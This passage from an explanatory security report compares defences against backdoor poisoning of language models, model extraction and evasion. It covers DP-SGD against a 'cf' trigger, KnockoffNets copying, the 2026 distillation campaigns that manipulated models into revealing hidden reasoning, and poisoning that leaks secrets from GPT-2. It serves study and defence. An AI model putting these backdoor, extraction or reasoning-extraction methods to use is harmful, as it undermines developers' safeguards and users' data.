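Here *M* is the training procedure and $\delta_{dp}$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller privacy budget $\epsilon_{dp}$ means stricter privacy. This budget is unrelated to the ε that limits an adversarial perturbation.

The usual method is called DP-SGD. At each training step, every record in the batch has a gradient $g_i$, which describes how the parameters should change to reduce the loss on that record. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* and adds random noise to the total:

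$$\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\text{noise}$$

One poisoned record can shift the parameters by at most *C*, and the noise can hide a shift of that size. But *k* poisoned records that all push in the same direction can shift the parameters by up to *k* times *C*. The noise doesn't grow with *k*, so enough poisoned records will overcome it.

Waheed and colleagues measured this in 2026 on the film-review classifier described earlier, Llama-3.2-3B with "cf" as its trigger. DP-SGD acted only during training, while ONION also removed triggers at inference time. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

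| Poisoned records (of 67,349) | Ordinary training | Private training, $\epsilon_{dp}=8$ | Private training, $\epsilon_{dp}=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records, private training almost eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. With 673 it halved the success rate, and with 3,367 it made hardly any difference. The looser privacy budget was almost as effective as the stricter one and reduced accuracy on normal reviews much less, by at most 2.0 points compared with up to 7.6.

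Private training therefore made the attack harder but did not rule it out. For near-certain control, the attacker needed at most 67 records against ordinary training and somewhere between 673 and 3,367 against private training, at least ten times as many. That may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can edit thousands of web pages.

Waheed and colleagues connect the pattern to a known theorem on poisoning private models. To reduce the cost that the attack is trying to minimise by a factor of τ, an attacker must alter at least

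$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{dp}}\log\tau$$

records. The theorem does imply that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but it is far too weak to guarantee the result at 67. With a privacy budget of 1, it would allow 67 records to reduce the cost by a factor of e<sup>67</sup>, or about 10<sup>29</sup>. The protection in this experiment must come from how shortened gradients and noise behave in practice, and a cleverer poisoner might get around it.

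Other tests of private training have given mixed results. Waheed and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jagielski and Oprea, which found that private models could be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. They also cite a 2020 paper by Hong and colleagues, which attributed private training's benefit against poisoning to shortening the gradients alone. The useful settings in that paper gave too little privacy to certify. Gao and colleagues included DP-SGD in their comparison on CIFAR-10, where the poisoner controlled at least 500 images. DP-SGD reduced the success of one small random patch from 99% to 4%, but a checkerboard of similar size still worked nearly every time. Average backdoor success was still 76%, and accuracy on normal images fell to 71%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 23%.

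Fine-tuning a large pretrained model, as Waheed and colleagues did, evidently tolerates the noise much better than training an image classifier from scratch. Theirs is also the only one of these results about a backdoor in a language model, and they tested one crude trigger on one simple task.

### What private training costs against evasion

Training with DP-SGD can make a model easier to evade. Duddu and colleagues report two reasons from the literature. DP-SGD leaves training examples closer to the model's decision boundary, so a smaller change is enough to move them across it. It also makes the loss less smooth, so a small change in the input can have a large effect.

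Some privately trained models nevertheless look robust in tests. Many evasion attacks use gradients to decide how to change an input, and private training can make these gradients uninformative, an effect called gradient masking. These attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original input, where attacks that don't use gradients can find them. A developer who tested a private model only with standard gradient attacks could wrongly conclude that it resists evasion.

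Private training may not have to make models easier to evade. Duddu and colleagues cite Bu and Zhang (2023), who found that it can produce robust models if the developer chooses suitable settings, such as the limit on gradient length and the amount of noise. Nobody yet has a clear account of when this works. Waheed and colleagues did not test their privately trained language model against evasion, so it is unknown whether the training that protected it at 67 poisoned records also made it easier to evade. Their software can't yet combine private and adversarial training, because both take place during training.

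Differential privacy can protect against evasion when a defender adds noise to the pixels of an input instead of to the training gradients, as in work by Lecuyer and colleagues that Duddu and colleagues mention. The guarantee then limits how much any small change in the pixels can affect the model's answer, much as randomized smoothing does. This version is not designed to limit the influence of a training record.

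### Predicting side effects from overfitting and memorization

Testing every defence against every attack would take a lot of work, so Duddu and colleagues looked for common causes that would let a developer predict side effects. They conjecture that most can be traced to overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. It memorizes a particular record *i* if it gets that record right only because the record was in the training set *S*:

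$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[f_{S}(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs with and without the record. Suppose one newsletter in a company's archive is wrongly labelled "spam". If filters trained with it classify it as spam 95% of the time and filters trained without it do so 5% of the time, its memorization score is 0.9.

This measure also shows a weakness of private training. When thousands of poisoned emails teach the same trigger, removing any one of them barely changes the filter, so each scores near zero. The filter has learned the trigger as a general rule, and limiting the influence of individual records can't prevent that.

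Duddu and colleagues list ten factors that affect overfitting or memorization, including the size of the dataset, the capacity of the model and the distance of training examples from the decision boundary. They draw on earlier studies to record how each defence and each attack is related to these factors. To predict a defence's side effect on an attack, a developer finds the factors the two share. The defence should make the attack easier if both relationships run in the same direction, and harder if they run in opposite directions.

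For private training and evasion, there are three shared factors.

| Factor | Relationship to private training | Relationship to evasion | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the data's tail (how many classes have few examples) | Works less well with a longer tail | Easier with a longer tail | Evasion becomes harder |
| Smoothness of the loss | Reduces it | Easier when it is low | Evasion becomes easier |
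| Distance of training examples from the boundary | Reduces it | Easier when it is short | Evasion becomes easier |

The factors lead to different predictions, so the developer has to decide which matter most. Duddu and colleagues prioritise smoothness and distance because evasion attacks exploit them directly and the defence changes them. The length of the tail is a property of the dataset, so the training method does not affect it. The overall prediction is therefore that private training makes evasion easier, which matches most reported results but not Bu and Zhang's.

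This agreement is weaker evidence for the framework than it seems, because the entries for smoothness and distance come largely from the same studies that found private models easier to evade. Duddu and colleagues made two new predictions and confirmed them by experiment, but both were about privacy attacks. One was that training a model to treat social groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct the model's inputs. The other was that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would reveal more about the make-up of its training data.

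The framework is least helpful for the combinations most relevant to this section. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that it has too few suitable factors to determine how adversarial training or private training affects poisoning. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest a further difficulty, because the effect of adversarial training on poisoning changed with the shape of the trigger, which isn't one of the framework's ten factors.

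The framework also can't settle how evasion is affected by outlier removal, which deletes unusual training records to defend against poisoning. Duddu and colleagues' survey nevertheless lists outlier removal as making evasion less effective, which would directly link cleaning data to resisting evasion. The survey cites Grosse and colleagues (2017), who used statistical tests to detect adversarial examples before they reached the model. These tests screen inputs at inference time and don't require deleting training records, so they aren't evidence about outlier removal.

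Cleaning the training data in this way could even make evasion easier. Duddu and colleagues note that some outliers are rare but genuine examples that a model needs, so deleting them and retraining increases overfitting and lowers accuracy. Elsewhere in the survey, they associate overfitting with a more complicated decision boundary, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

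## Whether clean training data make a model harder to copy

The claim that secure training data make a model harder to extract has much less support than the claim about evasion. Someone copying a model works from its answers, not its training data. Clean data could therefore hinder copying only by making those answers harder to imitate, and there is little evidence that they do.

### Copying a model step by step

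The simple spam filter from earlier converts an email's total word weight *s* into a score *p*. Anyone who sees the score can reverse this step:

$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an email contains only one word, its total is that word's weight. A score of 0.95 means a weight of ln 19, or about 2.94. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, a copier can recover the whole filter, apart from rounding in the scores, by sending 10,000 one-word emails. The attack takes the same number of queries whether the company's archive was clean or poisoned. The copier would also recover the weight of a trigger phrase planted by a poisoner, provided the phrase was among the queries. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) reviews earlier attacks that recovered simple models by solving equations in this way.

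Nobody can solve for the weights of a large network so easily, so copiers settle for an approximation. Khaled and colleagues used an attack from 2019 called KnockoffNets. One of their victims was a ResNet-34 network that read house numbers in street photographs, from a dataset called SVHN. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker collected up to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of general images, and shrank them to the size the victim expected.
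2. The attacker sent each photograph to the victim and stored the probabilities that came back for the ten digits.
3. The attacker picked a different network design, VGG-16, because an outsider wouldn't know the victim's.
4. The attacker trained this network to reproduce the stored probabilities.

The last step typically minimises, for each query *q*, the loss

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{9} f_k(q)\,\ln g_k(q)$$

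where $f_k(q)$ is the victim's probability for digit *k* and $g_k(q)$ is the copy's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. It may seem odd to question a digit reader with pictures of dogs and teapots. But if a teapot gets 60% for "0" and 30% for "6", the copier learns something about how much a closed curve counts towards each digit.

With 15,000 queries, the copy gave the same answer as the victim model on 57.5% of test images. Agreement rose to 72.0% with 25,000 queries and 84.8% with 50,000. The researchers also copied a handwritten-digit classifier by sending it pictures of clothes.

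A chatbot's interface usually returns text without probabilities, so the copier trains on the text itself. If $a_{j,t}$ is the *t*-th token of the answer to prompt $q_j$, the copier solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ -\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\ln g_\phi\big(a_{j,t}\mid q_j,\,a_{j,1},\dots,a_{j,t-1}\big)$$

None of these steps requires access to the victim's training records or any corruption in them. What the copier does need is a victim whose answers are worth having. Two models can differ in being right or wrong only on inputs where they give different answers, so

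$$\big|\text{accuracy}(g)-\text{accuracy}(f)\big|\ \le\ 1-\text{fidelity}$$

A copy with 99% fidelity is therefore within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. If a company corrects its labels and its filter improves from 90% to 95% accuracy, a copier who achieves the same fidelity as before gets most of that improvement without correcting any labels. On this reasoning, better data make a model more attractive to copy.

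### Removing outliers from the training data

Waheed and colleagues tested whether a common cleaning method affects extraction. They used four datasets: CENSUS (demographic records), LFW (photographs of faces), FMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They gave each training record a Shapley value, which is its average effect on performance across possible training sets. They then deleted 10% to 40% of the records according to these values, retrained the model and extracted it.

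| Dataset | Original's accuracy: all records → 40% removed | Copy's fidelity | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENSUS | 84.6% → 77.6% | 99.1% → 99.0% | 84.6% → 77.6% |
| LFW | 81.4% → 78.3% | 94.6% → 93.5% | 81.0% → 76.1% |
| FMNIST | 83.5% → 75.2% | 92.9% → 88.8% | 82.7% → 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% → 70.5% | 86.5% → 83.6% | 82.0% → 71.6% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that outlier removal does not meaningfully affect extraction, and treat changes of less than five points as normal variation. This slightly understates the effect on FMNIST and CIFAR-10, where fidelity fell by about four and three points, several times the reported standard errors. Copying probably became slightly harder on those datasets. But outlier removal also lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by eight points on FMNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, which honest customers would notice. The copies became less accurate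 too, mostly because the models they were copied from were less accurate.

The paper describes the records that the procedure removed as the least influential in one passage and the most influential in another. Deleting a tenth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by eight points, which is hard to explain if those records contributed little, so the procedure may have removed useful examples.

A more serious limit is that nobody had poisoned the datasets. The test measures a side effect of cleaning unpoisoned data, so it can't show what a company would gain by removing real poison. Measuring that gain would require poisoning a dataset, extracting the model trained on it, then removing the poison, retraining the model and extracting it again with the same queries.

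Removing backdoors from the training data probably does little to make a model harder to copy. A good backdoor leaves the answers to ordinary inputs almost unchanged, and a copier who doesn't know the trigger will rarely include it in a query. The copy should therefore be about the same as a copy of a clean model, probably without the backdoor. Poison that lowers overall accuracy changes many more answers, but a copier can train on wrong answers as easily as on right ones.

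Neither Waheed and colleagues nor Khaled and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison training data to make a model easier to extract. The nearest result is the 2025 finding, cited by Wang and Luan, that planting a backdoor made a model harder to extract. An attacker might, for example, plant a trigger that makes a language model write out reasoning its owner keeps hidden. That reasoning would give a copier better training material, so clean data would be a real defence against copying. Souly and colleagues planted simpler behaviours with a few hundred documents but did not try this one.

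### Adversarial training and the ease of copying

Adversarial training changes what a model learns from far more than cleaning does, so it is a better candidate for an effect on extraction. The effect Khaled and colleagues found was an unwelcome one. They made adversarial examples from the training images in two ways. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

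which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the permitted range. They added the altered images to the training set, retrained the victim and ran the same extraction attack. The table gives the fidelity of the copies for some of the SVHN models.

| Victim's training | Victim's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
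|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| Single step, ε = 0.10 | 96.4% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| Single step, ε = 0.15 | 96.4% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 96.4% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 87.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 96.5% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 86.3% |

When the victim model had been adversarially trained, an attacker with 15,000 queries could copy it with up to eight points more fidelity. With 50,000 queries, the gain was at most 2.5 points, and at one setting there was none. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 1.2 times across its three datasets, though the largest on SVHN was 1.14 times.

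There is a plausible reason for this pattern. Suppose a model's score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance along a line, and a copier asks for the score at *n* evenly spaced points on a stretch of length 1. Every point on that stretch is within 1/(2*n*) of a query, so a copier who simply reuses the nearest answer is wrong by at most

$$\frac{L}{2n}$$

Adversarial training penalises answers that change over short distances, which in effect lowers *L*. When *L* is smaller, an attacker needs fewer queries to copy the model with the same precision. The size of *L* matters less as *n* grows, which fits the shrinking gain in the table.

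Still, I'd put only moderate weight on these numbers.

The paper reports one figure per setting with no error range. Two rows not shown here, for different victim models, have identical figures at two of the three query budgets, which looks like a transcription error. The adversarial examples came from a fixed batch made before retraining, whereas adversarial training normally makes new ones throughout. The victims lost no accuracy on ordinary images, unlike most adversarially trained models in the earlier experiments, so they may not have been very robust.

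Waheed and colleagues examined the same question using four datasets. Fidelity rose with the strength of adversarial training in most cases, and they suggested that the defence may increase the risk of extraction. But their table has no fidelity figure for an undefended model, so it can't show whether the defence raises fidelity compared with no defence. The first column below takes its figures from their outlier experiment, which includes undefended models on the same datasets.

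| Dataset | No defence | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSUS | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| FMNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Only FMNIST clearly supports the suggestion. On CENSUS, copies of adversarially trained models were less faithful at every strength. On LFW and CIFAR-10, they were less faithful at three of the four strengths, and the exceptions came from models that had largely failed. The LFW model at ε = 0.10 was only 66% accurate, and attacks barely lowered that on average. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every picture would behave this way, and any copy could match it. The CIFAR-10 model at that strength averaged 63% accuracy, with a standard error of 15 points.

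The comparison is rough. The undefended models in the two experiments differ by two or three points of accuracy on CENSUS and FMNIST, so the set-ups can't have been identical. It still shows that the risk does not increase in every case. Adversarial training seems to help some attackers copy a model, mainly those with few queries.

Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of adversarially trained models were about as robust as the originals. A thief would then get an expensive defence along with the model. However, their explanation refers to adversarial examples made to fool the original, and a copy can resist those just because it has different weaknesses. Attacking the copy directly would have been a harder test.

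### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Extraction of language models became an international dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained the same month of a campaign that had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests.

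These copiers sought accuracy more than fidelity. Anthropic reports that they targeted coding, using software tools and reasoning, among other abilities, and that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. The campaigns also illustrate how a better model attracts copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

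On 8 September the NSA, a US intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

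Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation in July that targeted its models' protected reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI withholds this text from users, but the operators manipulated the models into reproducing it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

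Reasoning is valuable to a copier because it contains hundreds of steps to imitate, while the final answer may be a single number. OpenAI tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

None of these campaigns depended on tampering with the victims' training data. OpenAI said that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Even if the companies had verified every training record by hash and signature, the copiers could have sent the same prompts and received the same answers.

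The countermeasures therefore apply to accounts, queries and outputs. Defences that Khaled and colleagues reviewed in 2022 check each user's queries for unusual patterns, such as many inputs unlike those the model was built for. Such patterns are hard to detect when the traffic is spread across so many accounts. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and OpenAI's figures for 24 and 25 July average four prompts per user, so both companies look for coordination between accounts. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks, shares technical indicators with other companies, and is developing ways to make outputs less useful for training. OpenAI bans whole networks at once, up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

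OpenAI has also fixed the flaw behind the July operation and made its models and interface better at withholding the models' reasoning. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This defence resembles protection against jailbreaks, since in both cases an attacker wants output that the developer has decided to withhold. A US government memo quoted by Lawfare says that the campaigns used jailbreaking techniques. Attackers can thus use evasion for extraction, and training a model to resist manipulation can help against both.

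Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent copying, though. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a prompt, its answer and, where available, a short summary. Training on these reconstructions substantially improved student models. O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning also hurts paying customers, who use it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

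The accusations are contested. The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Anthropic described the evidence behind its attributions, including internet addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence and declined to give more detail, citing security.

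Distillation is not illegal in itself. The three US agencies call it a legitimate technique, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, adds that some developers, including OpenAI, sell tools for it. The complaint is that the accused companies got the outputs through false accounts, resold access and ways round regional restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that such distillation often breaches a developer's terms of use, which makes it primarily a matter of contract. Definitions of adversarial distillation also vary. OpenAI uses the term for any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to improve another, while CNAS reserves it for copying US systems on behalf of foreign adversaries.

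### From a copy to an evasion attack

A copy can also help an attacker fool the original model. Each failed attempt against a live service uses up a query and may alert the owner, but an attacker with a copy can test thousands of inputs in private and send the service only the ones that fooled the copy.

The surrogate doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a linear filter has weights $w_j$ and the copy has weights $v_j$. A spammer can change each feature by up to ε and wants to lower the total *s*. With the true weights, the spammer would push every feature against the sign of its weight and lower *s* by ε times the sum of all the $|w_j|$. Using the copy's signs instead lowers it by

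$$\epsilon\sum_j w_j\,\text{sign}(v_j)=\epsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}}|w_j|-\sum_{\text{signs differ}}|w_j|\Big)$$

If the copy has the right sign for features that carry 90% of the total weight, the attack keeps 80% of its full effect (90% minus 10%), no matter how wrong the sizes of the copy's weights are. In a neural network, the gradient at an input plays the role of the weights, so transfer depends on whether the two models' gradients point in similar directions, which fidelity on ordinary inputs doesn't measure.

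An attacker copying a model can choose queries that reveal where the model's decision boundary lies. Khaled and colleagues describe a 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues that starts with a small set of inputs from the same distribution as the victim's data. The attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's answers to these inputs, finds which changes to the inputs most affect the surrogate's answers, and applies those changes to make new queries. The attacker then retrains the surrogate on the victim's answers to the new queries. Adversarial examples made on the finished surrogate also fooled the victim.

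Attacks can transfer between image classifiers even when the second model was not copied from the first. The ordinary adversarial examples in Nakkiran's tests and most of the natural backdoor triggers described earlier also fooled the second model. The models were similar because they had learned the same task from similar data. Cleaner data would therefore not necessarily reduce transfer, and might increase it if models shared more features and had fewer quirks of their own.

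The copies of language models that companies complained about in 2026 would be poor tools for rehearsing jailbreaks against the originals. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Such a copy is dangerous because it can be misused without a jailbreak, but an attacker rehearsing a jailbreak would need a copy that refuses the same requests as the original. The distillation campaigns mostly targeted coding and reasoning ability instead.

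Some attacks on one language model may also work on others, without the attacker having to copy a model first. According to Johnson, OpenAI said that the weakness behind the July campaign also exists in other AI models, and it shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who finds such a method on one company's model can try it on another's.

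## Whether secret training data hinder evasion and extraction

Keeping training data secret is different from keeping them correct, although one access control often does both. A password on a company's mail archive stops strangers from reading or editing its records. But anyone can add to a spam filter's training data by sending an email, even if they cannot read what other people sent. Anyone can also read a public dataset with published hashes, but nobody can change it unnoticed.

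The case for keeping training data secret is that an attacker who has the data can build a better surrogate model, which can serve as a copy and help in preparing evasive inputs. The benefit of secrecy depends on what the attacker can use instead.

### Copying with unrelated images

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested an attacker who doesn't know the victim model's training data, its design or what its output classes mean. The victims were classifiers for everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. For comparison, one attacker queried each victim with its own training images. Others used 1.2 million images from ImageNet or 550,000 from OpenImages, both public collections. More than 40% of the everyday-object classes also appeared in these collections, but at most 1% of the bird species and none of the eye-disease grades did.

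Orekondy and colleagues found that querying a model with random images from a different source than its training data still produced copies that performed well, even when the copies had a different network design. They also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about 30 US dollars.

Unrelated images can work as queries for stealing a model because the model's rule usually also applies outside the range of its training data. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, give the example of a classifier whose decision boundary is the line *y* = α*x*. Real inputs have *x* between 20 and 80, but an attacker can find α just as well from queries with *x* below 20. If the boundary followed different lines outside the real range, those queries would mislead the attacker, who would need to know that range.

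A victim model's outputs can also reveal what kind of data it was trained on. In one version of Knockoff Nets, a program chooses which categories of image to send next, favouring those the victim classifies with high confidence because they probably resemble the training data.

Knockoff Nets produces less accurate copies when the API returns less information. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the attack on a 94.6% accurate classifier, using 100,000 unrelated images. According to the results listed in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), the copy reached 88.2% accuracy when the victim returned a probability for every class, but 53.6% when it returned only the winning class. Accuracy also depends on the choice of images. In *Black-Box Ripper* (2020), Knockoff Nets copies were between 36.4% and 74.5% accurate across four settings on CIFAR-10. Copies made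 with that paper's own attack, which uses an image generator and an evolutionary search to produce queries, were between 69.9% and 79.0% accurate.

### What the original data are worth

Oliynyk and colleagues measured how much having the original training data helps an attacker copy a model. They tested attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only the predicted class. One attacker had the original training images, another had CINIC-10, a public dataset of similar images, and a third had images generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows the fidelity of the copies of one classifier.

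| Queries | Original images | Similar public images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Across the three victims, the original images gave an advantage of 9 to 13 points over similar public images at 1,000 queries, and about four points at 45,000. In the table, an attacker with similar images needed 5,000 queries to reach about the same fidelity as an attacker with 1,000 original images, so secrecy multiplied the number of queries needed by about five. That could matter if the API strictly limits each user's queries, but not much if queries are cheap and plentiful.

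The advantage over generated images was larger, at 13 to 21 points even with 45,000 queries, but it nearly disappears with a very large number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues list an earlier attack that used only artificial inputs and produced a copy with 94.0% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. It needed 20 million queries and the victim's full probabilities. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all of CIFAR-10 commercially would cost about $2,400, so an attack of that size would save money on labels only if each query cost less than 0.012 cents.

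Public pretrained models can help an attacker more than the secret data. A small network trained from scratch on 1,000 original images agreed with the same victim model 51% of the time. A ResNet-18 that started from public ImageNet weights reached 71.5% using only similar images, not the originals. The two networks differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but anyone can download both the ResNet-18 design and the weights.

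More accurate victims were also easier to copy faithfully, because the best copies matched 95% to 98% of a victim's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. This is further evidence against the idea that clean data hinder copying, since cleaning that raises a model's accuracy may also make it easier to copy. In Waheed and colleagues' experiments, however, copies reached 99% fidelity to a model of census records that was only 85% accurate, so a victim's accuracy isn't always a ceiling on fidelity, although Oliynyk and colleagues describe it as one.

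### When the labels leak too

Secrecy matters most when the training data have expensive labels. Shafran and colleagues gave attackers random shares of the CIFAR-10 training set and had them train copies of a victim model on its answers. A copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.1% with 50%, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Training on the true labels instead of the victim's answers gave nearly the same results and was no slower.

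A thief with a leaked, labelled dataset can train a competing model without querying the victim's, so defences that monitor the API would not detect the theft. The thief's model gets similar accuracy but not necessarily high fidelity, because a separately trained model makes some different mistakes.

Keeping training data secret also helps more if the victim model stops giving useful answers to unfamiliar inputs. Shafran and colleagues tested this with a model that returned plausible but false answers whenever its confidence was low. Attackers with little original data then did much worse, and sometimes did no better with extra queries than without them. The effect was weaker in some tests on a language task, because ordinary Wikipedia sentences were similar enough to the training text to get genuine answers.

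Many studies give the attacker data from the victim's own source, which makes copying look easier than it would be if the training data were secret. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, reserves 20% of each dataset for the attacker. That assumption is generous for medical scans, which are hard to get, but more realistic for a chatbot, since anyone can write suitable questions. The distillation campaigns of 2026 collected millions of answers about coding and reasoning, and none of the companies suggested in their accounts that the copiers had the victims' training data.

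### Little evidence on evasion

According to *D-ADD* (2025), early attacks that built surrogate models for evasion started from a few of the victim's training images. This shows that such data are convenient for an attacker, but not that they are necessary.

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples made on their copies fooled the original models. The rate was between 0% and 16%, even though the copies agreed with the originals on most ordinary images. They suspect that DeepFool, the method they used, makes changes too small to carry over to another model. The reported range does not separate attackers by the data they had, so it doesn't show whether the original data would have helped.

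High fidelity on ordinary inputs evidently does not guarantee successful evasion. Evasion also does not always need a good copy. In the earlier calculation for a linear filter, a surrogate whose weights had roughly the right signs was enough, and a spammer could train one on public spam collections and a personal inbox. The claim that secret training data hinder evasion remains mostly an assumption until someone varies the attacker's data and measures evasion directly.

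### How poison can reveal other people's records

Training data can leak even if nobody breaks into its storage. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that alter training data to breach confidentiality. A 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues sorts attacks in a grid by what the attacker controls and wants, but leaves the box for such attacks empty.

Suppose a spam filter classifies an email by a majority vote of the three most similar emails in its archive. To find out whether the archive contains a particular legitimate email, an attacker adds two exact copies of it, one labelled "legitimate" and one labelled "spam", and a slightly altered version labelled "spam". The attacker then queries the filter once with that email. If the original is in the archive, the three exact matches vote two to one for "legitimate". If it isn't, the altered version gets the third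 vote and the filter returns "spam".

The poison makes the filter's answer depend on whether a single record, the genuine email, was in the training data. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the email would not help the attacker, because the filter would then give the same answer with or without the original.

In a neural network, mislabelled copies of a record have a similar effect. They turn the correctly labelled record into an outlier, so its presence changes the model more. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, models trained without poisoning gave a photograph of a ship the label "ship" with a probability of at least 99.98%, whether or not they had trained on that photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled photograph and at most 2.4% for those that hadn't.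 Any probability above 2.4% therefore showed that the correctly labelled photograph was in the training data.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea to recover a secret from a language model. They trained small GPT-2 models on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted a random six-digit number after a known passage, the prefix *p*. The attacker tries every possible number *c* and gives it the score

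$$\text{score}(c)=\ln P_{\text{victim}}(c\mid p)\;-\;\operatorname*{average}_{k=1,\dots,N}\,\ln P_k(c\mid p)$$

The first term is the log probability that the victim assigns to *c* after the prefix. The second is the average of the same quantity over *N* comparison models, which the attacker trains on similar text without the secret. The attacker subtracts this average because any language model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463.

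The poison consisted of 64 copies of the prefix, each followed by zeros. These trained the model to predict zeros, so the one genuine continuation stood out more. The attacker also chose an unusual prefix, such as a piece of computer code. Together, these steps cut the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230, out of a million possibilities.

Much of this gain depended on choosing the prefix, which an outsider often can't do. Tramèr and colleagues measure leakage by "exposure":

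$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possibilities})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. The 64 poisoned passages alone raised average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which reduces the guesses by a factor of about 3.5. Choosing the prefix as well raised it to 11.4 bits, a reduction by a factor of 16 from the 7.4-bit baseline. The attacker also has to know at least eight tokens of the text just before the secret and get the model's probability for each candidate, which a chatbot that returns only text does not provide.

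### Loss Landscape Poisoning

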